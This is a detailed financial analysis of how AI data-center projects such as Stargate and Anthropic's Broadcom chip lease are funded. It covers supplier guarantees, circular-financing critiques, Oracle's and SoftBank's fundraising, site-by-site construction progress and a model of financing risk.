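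The first signed guarantee lets SB Energy sell the building with its lease but keep the right to collect from Nvidia, provided the buyer signs a waiver. If OpenAI then defaulted, Nvidia would pay SB Energy even though it no longer owned the building. In Perera's example, the waiver reduces the bank's recovery on a hypothetical $80 million loan from the full amount to $75 million, while Nvidia pays $10 million either way. Later lenders therefore have to check who holds the guarantee as well as whether there is one.

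Nvidia stands to gain if the campus opens, because it will be the only chip supplier to the part it supports and expects to sell $150 billion to $200 billion of equipment for each generation of chips installed there. It also paid $1.5 billion in advance for SB Energy shares. By mid-November it had paid nothing under the guarantees.

### Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips

The other large example is a deal for chips and networking equipment, which lose value faster than buildings. In October 2026, a new special-purpose company obtained $63 billion of financing to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes two layers of debt. Three banks are arranging the senior loans, which have first claim on the equipment, and Blackstone is committing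 money to a second layer, which is repaid only after the senior loans.

The senior loans come to about $43.5 billion, or 69 percent of the total, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom protects these lenders if Anthropic defaults. If the equipment then sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding lease amount, Broadcom pays the difference, according to its filing, as reported in International Business Times' *Broadcom Stock Tumbles 7% as Redburn Downgrade Flags $43 Billion AI Backstop*.

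Suppose Anthropic defaults when $40 billion is outstanding on the lease, the special-purpose company owes its lenders the same amount, and the equipment sells for $15 billion. Broadcom has to bring the total up to 72.5 percent of $40 billion:

0.725 × 40 = $29 billion

29 − 15 = $14 billion from Broadcom

40 − 29 = $11 billion lost by the lenders

Broadcom says its support is equivalent to the senior part of the debt. If the senior lenders are owed the full $29 billion, the second layer takes the entire loss. The results at other prices are as follows.

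| Sale price ($bn) | Broadcom pays ($bn) | Senior lenders lose ($bn) | Second-layer lenders lose ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 29 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 15 | 14 | 0 | 11 |
| 0 | 29 | 0 | 11 |

The senior lenders are safe whatever the chips sell for, as long as Broadcom can pay. In effect, they are lending to Broadcom, with the chips as extra security. The second-layer lenders depend on Anthropic and the resale market, and they would lose everything they lent if chip prices fell moderately.

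#### How large Broadcom's risk is

Broadcom puts its maximum liability at about $43 billion. This is almost exactly equal to the senior debt, so Broadcom seems to assume that the equipment would sell for nothing. Its exposure grows as equipment arrives and then falls as Anthropic pays. TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Broadcom, 63 miliardi per Anthropic* describes a company chart in which the exposure declines in a straight line to zero over five years.

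An early default would therefore be the most dangerous. After two years of even payments, 60 percent of the lease is outstanding, and Broadcom pays only if the equipment sells for less than 44 percent of the original lease amount. After four years, that threshold falls to 15 percent. Broadcom thinks it is unlikely to have to pay, because it expects Anthropic to become very profitable and the equipment to hold its value.

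Those two protections could fail together. The most likely buyers of a gigawatt of used AI chips are other labs and cloud companies. If Anthropic failed because a rival took its customers, that rival might want the chips. But if it failed because demand for AI had fallen, few companies would want them, and Broadcom would also be selling fewer new ones.

The June deal came with a similar guarantee of up to $29 billion. If the two guarantees are separate, Broadcom could owe up to $72 billion, three times the $24 billion of cash it held in August. It generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to early August, and at that rate it could cover the remaining $48 billion in about a year. It probably could not sustain that rate if its largest AI customers had stopped paying.

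ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent almost two months persuading banks to join the $63 billion financing. Some became nervous in the final weeks and stayed in only after Tan negotiated with their leaders over a weekend. They obtained higher interest rates and further assurances about Broadcom's support, but that support covered at most 68 percent of the financing, compared with 83 percent in June.

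Broadcom's shares fell about 7 percent in a day in November after analysts at Redburn cited the guarantee in a downgrade, although other chip shares fell that day too. The rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short time. Broadcom may soon make another, since International Business Times reports that the company is considering more than $50 billion of financing to help OpenAI buy chips.

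#### Borrowing to pay the rent

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) to Broadcom or a financing partner Broadcom chooses. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* compares this with Anthropic's $125.2 billion commitment to a five-year chip lease. The notes could pay for about a third of the lease, or roughly the first 20 months if the rent were the same every month. Anthropic did not expect to issue any before its stock market listing in November.

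If Anthropic used the notes to pay rent on equipment that Broadcom guarantees, Broadcom would still be exposed to Anthropic. Each payment would reduce the guaranteed amount, but Anthropic would owe Broadcom or its partner on the notes instead. The lease would look healthy to the other lenders because Anthropic paid the rent on time, even though it had borrowed the money.

The notes also offer little protection if Anthropic defaults. Reuters reports that some defaults would make much of the lease due immediately and restrict Anthropic's ability to use the notes to pay it. Anthropic could borrow to make a payment on time, but it might lose that option after missing one. It has already placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

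### The charge of circular financing

Critics call AI financing circular because of these arrangements. In the simplest version, a supplier gives money to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. The supplier reports higher sales, although no money came in from outside. Michael Burry, an investor who is betting against Nvidia's shares, responded to the $250 billion proposal with "around and around we go," according to Constantin.

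Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the Ohio deal was not circular financing, and the company explains that OpenAI will pay the lease. A guarantor pays only if the tenant defaults. But Nvidia and Amazon, another supplier, also paid about $45 billion for OpenAI shares in 2026, which is probably more than OpenAI spent on computing that year.

This criticism is weaker for Anthropic, at least for its present bills. In the third quarter of 2026, payments from its customers covered nearly all of its computing costs. But Broadcom's guarantees are largely for equipment that arrives in 2027 and later, when the bills will be much larger.

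#### The telecom precedent

Critics often compare these deals with the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. By 2000, Lucent had promised about $8 billion of such financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. One customer, Winstar, had a credit agreement with Lucent worth up to $2 billion. It went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. When many of these customers failed, the suppliers lost both the loans and the future sales.

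Broadcom's maximum exposure of $72 billion is about 60 percent of its yearly revenue at the summer's pace, a larger share than Lucent's. The comparison overstates the danger, because Broadcom would first recover whatever the chips were worth. Nvidia also extends supplier credit of a more ordinary kind. Perera reports that its customers owed it $81 billion in late October, up $18 billion in a quarter, although the increase does not mean that anyone paid late.

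Suppliers argue that demand for AI is real and that revenue comes later because labs can't sell computing power they don't yet have. Nvidia says labs are growing faster than their credit can support. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, told investors that the company was helping two leading labs "bridge the gap between their current cash flow and the significant upfront investments," according to SiliconANGLE.

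The state of the market supports this argument. In 2026 Anthropic said it could not get enough computing to meet demand, and SpaceX rented out spare capacity at well above the usual price, whereas much of the fiber-optic cable from the telecom boom lay unused when the bust came. The Ohio site also attracted other possible tenants. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had spoken to the US commerce secretary about it.

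But demand for telecom services was real too, and internet traffic kept growing after the crash. The carriers failed because they had borrowed in expectation of faster growth. A shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of demand in 2029, when the first Ohio buildings should be open and most of Broadcom's equipment should be in use. Financing of this kind can work even if it is circular, as long as outside revenue grows quickly enough to replace the suppliers' money. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co described the financing to Reuters as a concentrated bet on two companies producing enough revenue to support all of it.

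### Warnings from central banks

Official bodies have worried mostly about how losses would spread. In its Financial Stability Report of late November 2026, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to reach others (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI producing the profits investors expected.

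The Broadcom deal shows how one lab's default could affect loans to other projects. If Anthropic defaulted, the second-layer lenders would lose money first and Broadcom would have to pay the banks. Broadcom might then have less money to support OpenAI's purchases, and a forced sale of Anthropic's chips would lower the value of the collateral behind other loans. Banks that thought they had lent to separate projects could find that those projects all depended on the same few labs and suppliers.

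In January, the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, estimated in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing some years earlier. These borrowers paid about the same margin over the benchmark interest rate as other companies. That is hard to reconcile with share prices, which reflected expectations of exceptional growth and carried exceptional risk. Either the lenders were charging too little or the shareholders were expecting too much. The higher rates that banks demanded for the Broadcom deal in October suggest that lenders had begun to charge more for the risk.

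Neither institution predicted a crash. Their evidence covers how much companies have borrowed and how closely they depend on each other, but it cannot show whether the labs will earn enough to pay.

### The argument over a government backstop

A government could guarantee these loans more cheaply than any chipmaker, and OpenAI briefly seemed to be asking for this. At a conference in November 2025, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was looking to banks, private investors and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. She said a "backstop," or guarantee, would lower its borrowing costs and let it borrow more against each dollar of shareholders' money. The appeal follows from the coverage calculation, since a guarantee matters most when lenders do not trust the borrower's tenant.

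Critics took this as an advance request for a bailout. Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word "backstop" had confused her point. The next day Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He made an exception for chip factories in the United States, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren still wrote to press for assurance that taxpayers would not have to cover OpenAI's commitments.

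In Ohio, Nvidia has since agreed to give much of the support that Friar described. The campus will also rely on a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant that the US government owns and Japan is financing under a trade deal, Hindustan Times reports. Japan has pledged $33 billion for the plant, according to The Straits Times. The government's role is consistent with Altman's statement, because it has not promised to pay OpenAI's rent or its landlord's debts. But if OpenAI left and SB Energy could not find another tenant, the government would own a power plant with far fewer customers than it had planned for.

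## What happened to Stargate after the first phase

In March 2025, Oracle was building a first section of 100,000 chips at Abilene, and nobody was obliged to fund anything further. Since then, OpenAI has signed contracts for several more gigawatts, and Oracle and SoftBank have raised well over $100 billion, though they did not spend all of it on Stargate. When OpenAI leased the Ohio campus in August 2026, Abilene was still the only US Stargate site known to have chips running.

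### Abilene, building by building

The first section went well. Crusoe started building the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced a year later that they were running. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and their power plants, calls this the fastest construction the firm has measured. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a later opening date for the second building, December 2025. Each building holds about 50,000 GB200 chips, so these two are the first section that Patel described. Epoch estimates that they cost $7.8 billion, slightly above Patel's $6 billion to $7 billion.

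| Buildings | Running by | Server power so far (MW) | Estimated cost so far ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | 103 | 3.9 |
| 2 | December 2025 | 206 | 7.8 |
| 3 and 4 | Between May and September 2026 | 412 | 15.6 |
| 5 and 6 | September 2026 | 618 | 23.4 |
| 7 and 8 | November 2026 or later | 824 | 31.2 |

Oracle confirmed in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch estimates from satellite images that the last two opened around November 1, but Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete" on November 20. The firm figure for capacity at the end of 2026 is therefore 618 megawatts, though actual capacity may be as high as 824 megawatts.

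The later buildings took longer than the first two. Building permits listed March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth, but they were still not online in June, according to Cleanview. Epoch AI had counted them as running in April, then halved its estimate after Oracle wrote that only 200 megawatts were in use. Epoch also moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

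Power was one of the difficulties. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Crusoe built a gas plant on the site because the grid could not supply enough electricity in time. In the first winter, trouble with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers, including gas plants, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with a typical $9 billion to $11 billion for an empty building with a power connection. A gas plant at the prices Patel quoted would add at most $3.5 billion, so building quickly probably raised the cost in other ways. An OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's "fail and iterate" approach had "definitely not been cheap."

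Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana, which uses grid power, passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much.

#### The expansion that went to Microsoft

In September 2025, Oracle planned to add 600 megawatts at Abilene, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*. OpenAI dropped the expansion in March 2026 and decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe to take an adjacent 900-megawatt site. The two figures probably describe roughly the same capacity, since 600 megawatts of server power at Abilene would need almost 900 megawatts in total.

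OpenAI will therefore have about 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene, and Microsoft will have 0.9. Patel thought the first $100 billion was supposed to buy OpenAI a 2.2-gigawatt site, and OpenAI's share is little more than half that size.

A developer can survive losing a planned phase if someone else wants the site, as Crusoe did when it found a tenant with much better credit. OpenAI went on to lease far more capacity in Ohio, so the loss of this phase does not show that it had run out of money.

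#### The model that came out of it

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. GPT-6 came out in September 2026, so OpenAI probably did most of the training with only two to four of the site's buildings. Sales surged after the release, so the first phase produced a model that could help pay for later phases, as Patel had predicted.

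But OpenAI arranged most of the money for later phases without waiting for that model. It closed its $122 billion round in March 2026, when two buildings were running. It signed its main contract with Oracle even earlier, before any building at Abilene had opened.

### The 4.5-gigawatt contract with Oracle

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027. The contract requires 4.5 gigawatts of capacity in addition to Abilene, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion*. The contract averages $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, which is within Patel's range for long contracts. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $10 billion at the time.

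OpenAI now owed rent on the later sites, and Oracle could borrow against that rent. But OpenAI had far less money than the contract required, so its ability to pay still depended on future revenue and investors.

Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) reports that the new locations would take planned capacity to seven gigawatts within three years. TechRepublic wrote that more than $400 billion had gone towards Stargate by then. That figure must have been the planned cost, because construction had barely begun at most of the sites.

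Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives each site's developer and planned size as of April. For every site, it lists Oracle or SoftBank as the future owner of the chips, rather than the joint company that the partners announced in January 2025. The sizes in the table are for total power, and the last column adds any later news.

| Site | Developer | Owner of the chips | Planned size (GW) | Latest known progress |
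|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 | Six of eight buildings delivered, September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 | First racks almost ready for handover, November 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | Oracle | 2.2 | Under construction, October 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 | Foundation work, March 2026 |
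| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 | Foundation work, February 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 | Frame and roof of first building, March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 | Some land cleared, February 2026 |

Oracle's four sites after Abilene add up to 6.9 gigawatts of total power, or roughly 5.3 gigawatts of server power. That is enough for the contract, even if one or two buildings are never built. Epoch expected all four sites to reach full size in late 2028.

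#### Shackelford County

Shackelford, about 20 kilometers from Abilene, is the furthest along. Vantage announced a $25 billion campus there in August 2025, and land clearing began that month. Vantage pays for the buildings with backing from the investment firms DigitalBridge and Silver Lake, while Oracle buys the chips.

The opening date depends on whether "open" means partly or fully running. Vantage promised to hand over its first building in late 2026. Oracle said in November that the campus had all its permits and that Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks would be ready for handover within weeks. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, last updated in July, projects that the first building will not be fully running until August 2027, six months after the completion date in a state filing. Both timelines could be right if Oracle hands over the racks a few at a time. Either way, the site had probably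 contributed little or no computing by early December 2026.

Epoch estimates the cost of the finished campus, with 1.4 gigawatts of server power, at $53 billion. That is probably too low, because Nvidia expects about $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips, which would come to $56 billion for this campus, not counting the buildings.

#### New Mexico

The New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, has had the most trouble. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* reports that the county approved it in September 2025 after months of local opposition. The developers priced it at $165 billion and expected to deliver it in 2026. That price is more than twice what 2.2 gigawatts would cost by Epoch's estimates, so it may include replacement chips or a later expansion.

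In March 2026, the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have brought gas to the site. The developers have replaced their planned turbines and diesel generators with fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. Oracle was reporting strong progress by October, according to Asianet Newsable's *BE Stock Adds 3% After Oracle Signals Project Jupiter 'Moving Quickly'*. However, completion is about two years later than the developers first said.

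Oracle has reportedly signed an 18-year lease on the campus, but its contract with OpenAI runs for five years. If OpenAI did not renew, Oracle would owe rent for another decade or more and would need new customers for the buildings.

### The sites that SoftBank was to supply

SoftBank's two sites, Milam County and Lordstown, have fallen further behind. In September 2025, OpenAI said the two sites could together provide 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, or by March 2027. Lordstown turned out to be mainly a server factory, and the town has since banned further data centers. Milam County's first building was scheduled for October 2026, according to regulatory filings, and Epoch expects the site to reach its full 1.2 gigawatts only in late 2028.

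OpenAI signed a lease for the whole Milam County site in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) also announced then that it and SoftBank would each invest $500 million in SB Energy, the landlord, and that the investment firm Ares had supplied another $800 million. The $1.8 billion was for SB Energy's whole business, which included several other campuses. At Epoch's prices, the Milam County site would cost around $13 billion without its chips, and the chips would cost about twice that. In the announcement, OpenAI named no lender for the site or the chips.

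SB Energy therefore had a tenant and some starting capital, but still lacked most of the money. The much larger Ohio lease followed seven months later, and Nvidia provided a guarantee to help raise the loans. The campus's first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

### How Oracle paid

Oracle has paid for most of the chips that Stargate uses. In fiscal 2026, which ended in May, it spent $23.7 billion more on operations and construction than it took in. Oracle (2026) reported raising $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity that year. It raised $30 billion of this within days of announcing a funding plan in February. Its cash flow looked much better the next quarter, but largely because customers paid in advance.

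| | Fiscal 2026 ($bn) | June to August 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 32.0 | 23.1 |
| Large customer prepayments included in that | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| Capital expenditure | 55.7 | 28.5 |
| Free cash flow | −23.7 | −5.4 |
| Free cash flow without the prepayments | −28.3 | −16.8 |
| Debt and shares sold | 48 | 20 |

Oracle (2026) listed $125.3 billion of borrowings at the end of August. It already owed $92.6 billion in May 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*. Borrowings have therefore risen by about $33 billion since the OpenAI contract, although reports often present the full $125.3 billion as the price of the AI buildout. Borrowings fell slightly over the summer because Oracle sold $20 billion of new shares on the stock market and repaid some debt. These figures exclude leases. With leases included, Oracle owed about $167 billion in May 2026.

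#### Chips that customers pay for

Oracle has also reduced the amount it must raise itself by having customers fund some of the hardware. Some pay for their chips in advance, and others buy the chips and supply them for Oracle to run. By June 2026 these arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware.

A prepayment works much like a loan from the customer. Oracle gets the cash now and owes computing later, so it receives no new cash when it records the revenue. When customers supply their own chips, Oracle's costs are lower, but so is the rent it can charge.

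Most of the $75 billion relates to contracts Oracle has signed since December 2025, several months after the large OpenAI deal. The prepayments therefore probably pay for other customers' chips more than for OpenAI's. They still help OpenAI indirectly, because Oracle can use more of its own cash and borrowing for the Stargate sites.

### What "fully funded" covers

At an investor meeting in October 2026, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion more in outside money through May 2030, half in shares and half in debt. Its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, called this "the final amount needed," according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. Oracle raised the money in early November. On November 20 it wrote that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI," as Asianet Newsable's *Oracle Secures Funding for OpenAI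 Infrastructure Contract Targets* reports.

Oracle had already said in June that it would raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027. The summer share sale was the first half of that, and the $20 billion was the second. The promise to stop raising money afterward was new, but Oracle has gone back on a similar statement before. In June it said it did not expect to issue any more debt in 2026, and in November it sold $10 billion of bonds.

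Oracle (2026) also attached conditions to the October promise. The limit excludes refinancing, so Oracle can still borrow to replace maturing debt. The plan depends on credit from suppliers, prepayments and customer-supplied chips. According to the November statement, the supplier credit is in place and any further talks with suppliers are optional.

Oracle's cash gives a rough idea of how much it depends on these other sources. Oracle had $37 billion of cash and securities at the end of August, and the November sale brings that to $57 billion. The company expects free cash flow to turn positive in the half-year that starts in December 2027, so the money has to last five quarters. Dividends take about $1.6 billion a quarter.

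With prepayments at the summer's level:

5 × (5.4 + 1.6) = $35 billion, leaving $22 billion

Without any prepayments:

5 × (16.8 + 1.6) = $92 billion, leaving Oracle $35 billion short

Oracle expects capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, so spending may rise above the summer's pace, but revenue should also rise as new buildings open. These numbers make Oracle's statement credible, provided customers and suppliers keep paying part of the cost. However, much of the funding is cash that Oracle expects to earn, so it is not secured in the sense that mattered in early 2025.

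#### What it leaves to OpenAI

Some of that expected cash is rent from OpenAI. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Oracle Stock Is Now Down Almost 70% From its Peak* that even if the construction is funded, Oracle might not deliver the capacity on time, and OpenAI might not pay for it.

The average bill of $60 billion a year is larger than OpenAI's revenue run rate of $50 billion in November 2026. OpenAI will owe less than that at first, because the sites open gradually and most of the capacity arrives in 2028. If OpenAI reaches the $280 billion of revenue it forecasts for 2030, Oracle's rent will take about a fifth of it, a manageable share. If revenue stays near its present level, OpenAI cannot pay Oracle in full without new investors.

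Oracle has little room for a shortfall in OpenAI's payments. The OpenAI contract makes up about 45 percent of Oracle's $664 billion of signed future revenue. Oracle aims for at least $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029, and it would lose roughly that much if OpenAI paid only half of an average year's bill and Oracle could not rent the capacity to someone else. "Fully funded" therefore means that Oracle expects to be able to build what OpenAI ordered, but that funding does not protect Oracle's shareholders if OpenAI cannot pay.

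### Why Oracle's shares fell after the raise

Oracle's shares fell 9 percent, to roughly $124, on November 2, when the company announced the final raise. They closed at $101.19 on November 20, shortly before the "fully funded" statement, and traded at $97.53 on December 4. Investors who bought new shares near the early November price had lost about a fifth of their money within five weeks.

The new shares explain very little of the fall in Oracle's stock. At $125 a share, Oracle was worth about $390 billion, so selling $10 billion of stock diluted existing shareholders by less than 3 percent. Some of the fall came from the wider market. On November 20, Oracle fell 8.5 percent while the S&P 500 fell at least 3 percent.

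The rest seems to reflect doubt about OpenAI. The shares jumped more than 12 percent after Oracle's statement, according to *Oracle Aktie bricht im Nachthandel ein* (2026), so some investors had been worried about the funding and were reassured. The gain did not last. finanzen.at's *Why Oracle Stock Slumped Today* (2026) links a fall of more than 8 percent on November 25 to concern that AI companies would be unable to pay suppliers such as Oracle. The shares fell another 9.4 percent on December 4, after the report of OpenAI's stalled sales.

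Lenders had become more cautious too, but they were still willing to lend. In July, the rating agency S&P cut its rating of Oracle's debt to BBB-, one step above junk grades, which indicate a substantial risk of default. Oracle paid up to 8.65 percent interest on the November bonds, and The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity* reports that investors offered as much as $38 billion for the $10 billion on sale. By early December, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had reached a record, according to MarketBeat's *Oracle (NYSE:ORCL) Stock Falls 9.4%*. A court had also allowed bondholders to proceed with a lawsuit alleging that Oracle failed to disclose risks tied to OpenAI.

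So Oracle could still raise money in November 2026, though doing so was costly. It can repay its lenders from its older software business even if the OpenAI contract brings in less than expected, but its shareholders depend on the growth the contract is supposed to produce.

### How SoftBank raised its part

In January 2025, SoftBank's reported share of Stargate was $19 billion, and the company seemed likely to sell assets to pay for it. It has since spent much more, mainly on OpenAI shares. Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) puts its total investment in OpenAI at $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13 percent. SoftBank paid the last $30 billion in three equal installments in April, July and October 2026.

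SoftBank first sold shares in Nvidia and T-Mobile. It then turned to borrowing because it did not want to sell assets it expected to rise in value, an executive told Reuters (*SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son’s all-in AI bet*, The Straits Times). In September it sold a record $11 billion of junk bonds at interest rates of up to 9.75 percent. Google's parent, Alphabet, had paid 5.2 percent on a similar bond the month before.

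SoftBank raised $56.5 billion between July and September 2026. Bonds and ordinary loans brought in $29.9 billion, and another $10 billion came from a loan whose terms depend on the value of OpenAI's shares. SoftBank got the remaining $16.6 billion by borrowing against its holdings in Arm and one of its investment funds, and by taking cash up front for Intel shares, with settlement later. It used $30 billion of this to repay a short-term loan, so at most $26.5 billion was additional money.

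SoftBank appears able to afford this by its own measures. Its net debt was 15.9 percent of the value of its holdings at the end of September, still well below its 25 percent limit. But much of that value is unrealized. SoftBank had paid $54.6 billion for its OpenAI stake by then and valued it at $99.6 billion.

If OpenAI's value falls far enough, SoftBank may have to provide more collateral for the $10 billion loan or repay it early. That would probably happen just when OpenAI was struggling to raise money elsewhere and most needed SoftBank's help. Investors seem aware of the connection, since SoftBank's shares fell 14.5 percent on November 20, the same day as Oracle's slide.

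Very little of the $64.6 billion went directly into Stargate sites. SoftBank mostly supports the program by keeping OpenAI solvent, since OpenAI can use the money to pay rent. SoftBank's direct spending has been smaller and less successful. One subsidiary paid $9.5 billion in advance for power equipment, then wrote off $2.9 billion of it because SoftBank had changed its plans. It expects to recover most of the rest from the Ohio project. These deposits add up when a company places them for many gigawatts at once, even though they are supposed to be the cheap part of a cluster.

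### The money claimed and the capacity built

Nobody has published a total for what the partners have spent, but around $80 billion seems a reasonable upper estimate. Spending $500 billion evenly over four years would have required about $235 billion by December 2026. Abilene accounts for about $31 billion of the estimate. The other six sites plan some 6.5 gigawatts of server power, and would add almost $50 billion if each had spent $7.5 billion per gigawatt, as much as the example site spends before its first racks arrive. That rate is high for sites that were still laying foundations in the spring, but it leaves out chips that Oracle bought in advance.

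Funding for the rest of Abilene arrived within about a year of the skeptics' claim. Some of the money for the 4.5-gigawatt contract is now in hand, and the rest is forecast. Adding the figures in the table's second column would count some money twice, because SoftBank's money goes to OpenAI, which pays rent to Oracle.

| Claim or plan in January 2025 | Money by December 2026 | Capacity by December 2026 |
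|---|---|---|
| First section of Abilene, $6bn to $7bn to build | About $7.8bn spent | 206 MW of server power running |
| Full Abilene site, 1.8 GW in use, $100bn to own and run | About $31bn to build a smaller campus | 618 to 824 MW of server power running |
| Oracle to contribute $7bn or less | $88bn of debt and shares sold since June 2025, for all its customers | Four more sites under construction, with first racks due at Shackelford |
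| SoftBank to contribute $19bn | $64.6bn in OpenAI shares, $0.5bn in SB Energy | None confirmed at Milam County or Lordstown |
| OpenAI to contribute $19bn | $98bn raised in 2026 without known conditions, for all its costs | Tenant at every site |
| $500bn over four years | Perhaps $80bn spent on the seven sites | Over 9 GW of total power planned, about 1 GW built |

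## How the fear that later money will not come changes what gets built

Most of Stargate's planned capacity depends on money that its partners expect to receive later. Anyone who funds an early phase of such a project has to judge both the project and whether other investors will pay for the rest. Economists define financing risk as the danger that those investors will refuse even though the project is going well. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) uses a mathematical model of startups to show that the fear of such a refusal can be self-fulfilling, because investors who doubt that others will fund the next phase decline to fund the present one.

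### A cluster in two phases

Suppose the first phase of a cluster costs $10 billion and has an even chance of success. If it succeeds, the second phase costs $40 billion and the finished project is worth $70 billion. If it fails, the investors stop and lose their $10 billion. Ignoring interest, the project's value at the start depends on how sure they are of getting the money for the second phase.

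| Money for phase two | Calculation | Value at the start ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain after a success | −10 + 0.5 × (70 − 40) | +5 |
| 60 percent likely after a success | −10 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (70 − 40) | −1 |
| All paid at the start | −50 + 0.5 × 70 | −15 |

Doubt about whether someone will fund phase two can turn a good investment into a bad one, even if the costs and the chance of success stay the same. Investors need a two-in-three chance of that funding to break even. Paying all $50 billion at the start removes the doubt, but the builder can then no longer stop if phase one fails. That happens half the time, and the builder then spends another $40 billion on a worthless project, which lowers the average result by $20 billion.

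Rational investors would not refuse to pay $40 billion for something worth $70 billion, because a company short of money could keep offering a larger share until someone accepted, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf prove. Doubt that later money will come is rational only if it reduces the value of the project itself.

A cluster could lose value in this way if customers hesitated to sign long contracts with a lab that might run out of money, or if the lab's researchers left. If those reactions cut the value of the finished project from $70 billion to $35 billion, phase two would cost more than it was worth, so investors would refuse to fund it and the fear would come true. If everyone instead expected the money to arrive, the project would keep its full value and investors would fund it.

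### What the model assumes and finds

The startup in the model needs the same sum each period until it fails or finds a buyer. Investors are rational, and together they have enough capital for every worthwhile project, but each can fund only one period. They all see the same signal of whether financial markets are open or closed to startups. A buyer pays less when markets are closed, because the startup has no other way to survive.

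In one set of values that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use, the startup needs 100 each period. It has a 20 percent chance of failing, a 50 percent chance of finding a buyer and a 30 percent chance of needing more money. A buyer pays 300 in an open market and 100 in a closed one. Each kind of market has an 80 percent chance of lasting another period, and investors require a 10 percent return. If investors pay only in open markets, the startup's value V in an open market is:

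V = [0.3 × 0.8 × V + 0.5 × (0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 100)] / 1.1 − 100

This gives V ≈ 23. The same method gives about −35 in a closed market, so investors refuse, as everyone expected. But if everyone expected funding in every market, buyers would always pay 300 and the startup would always be worth 50.

Having a richer investor does not by itself solve the problem, because funding the startup in a closed market would still lose money. It helps only if the investor can keep paying forever out of investment returns. At a 10 percent return, that requires invested capital of ten times the yearly cost, or $440 billion for a builder that spends $44 billion a year. Hyperscalers come closest to this position because they can pay from the profits of their other businesses.

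An investor can also protect the startup by promising the next payment in advance. With the values above, promising one extra period of funding adds about 16 to the startup's value, provided the investor can withdraw the promise if the startup fails. But a court may not be able to tell a failed startup from one that is short of money, and founders tend to spend whatever they have. If the startup spends the money even after it has failed, the promise costs another 18 and is no longer worth making.

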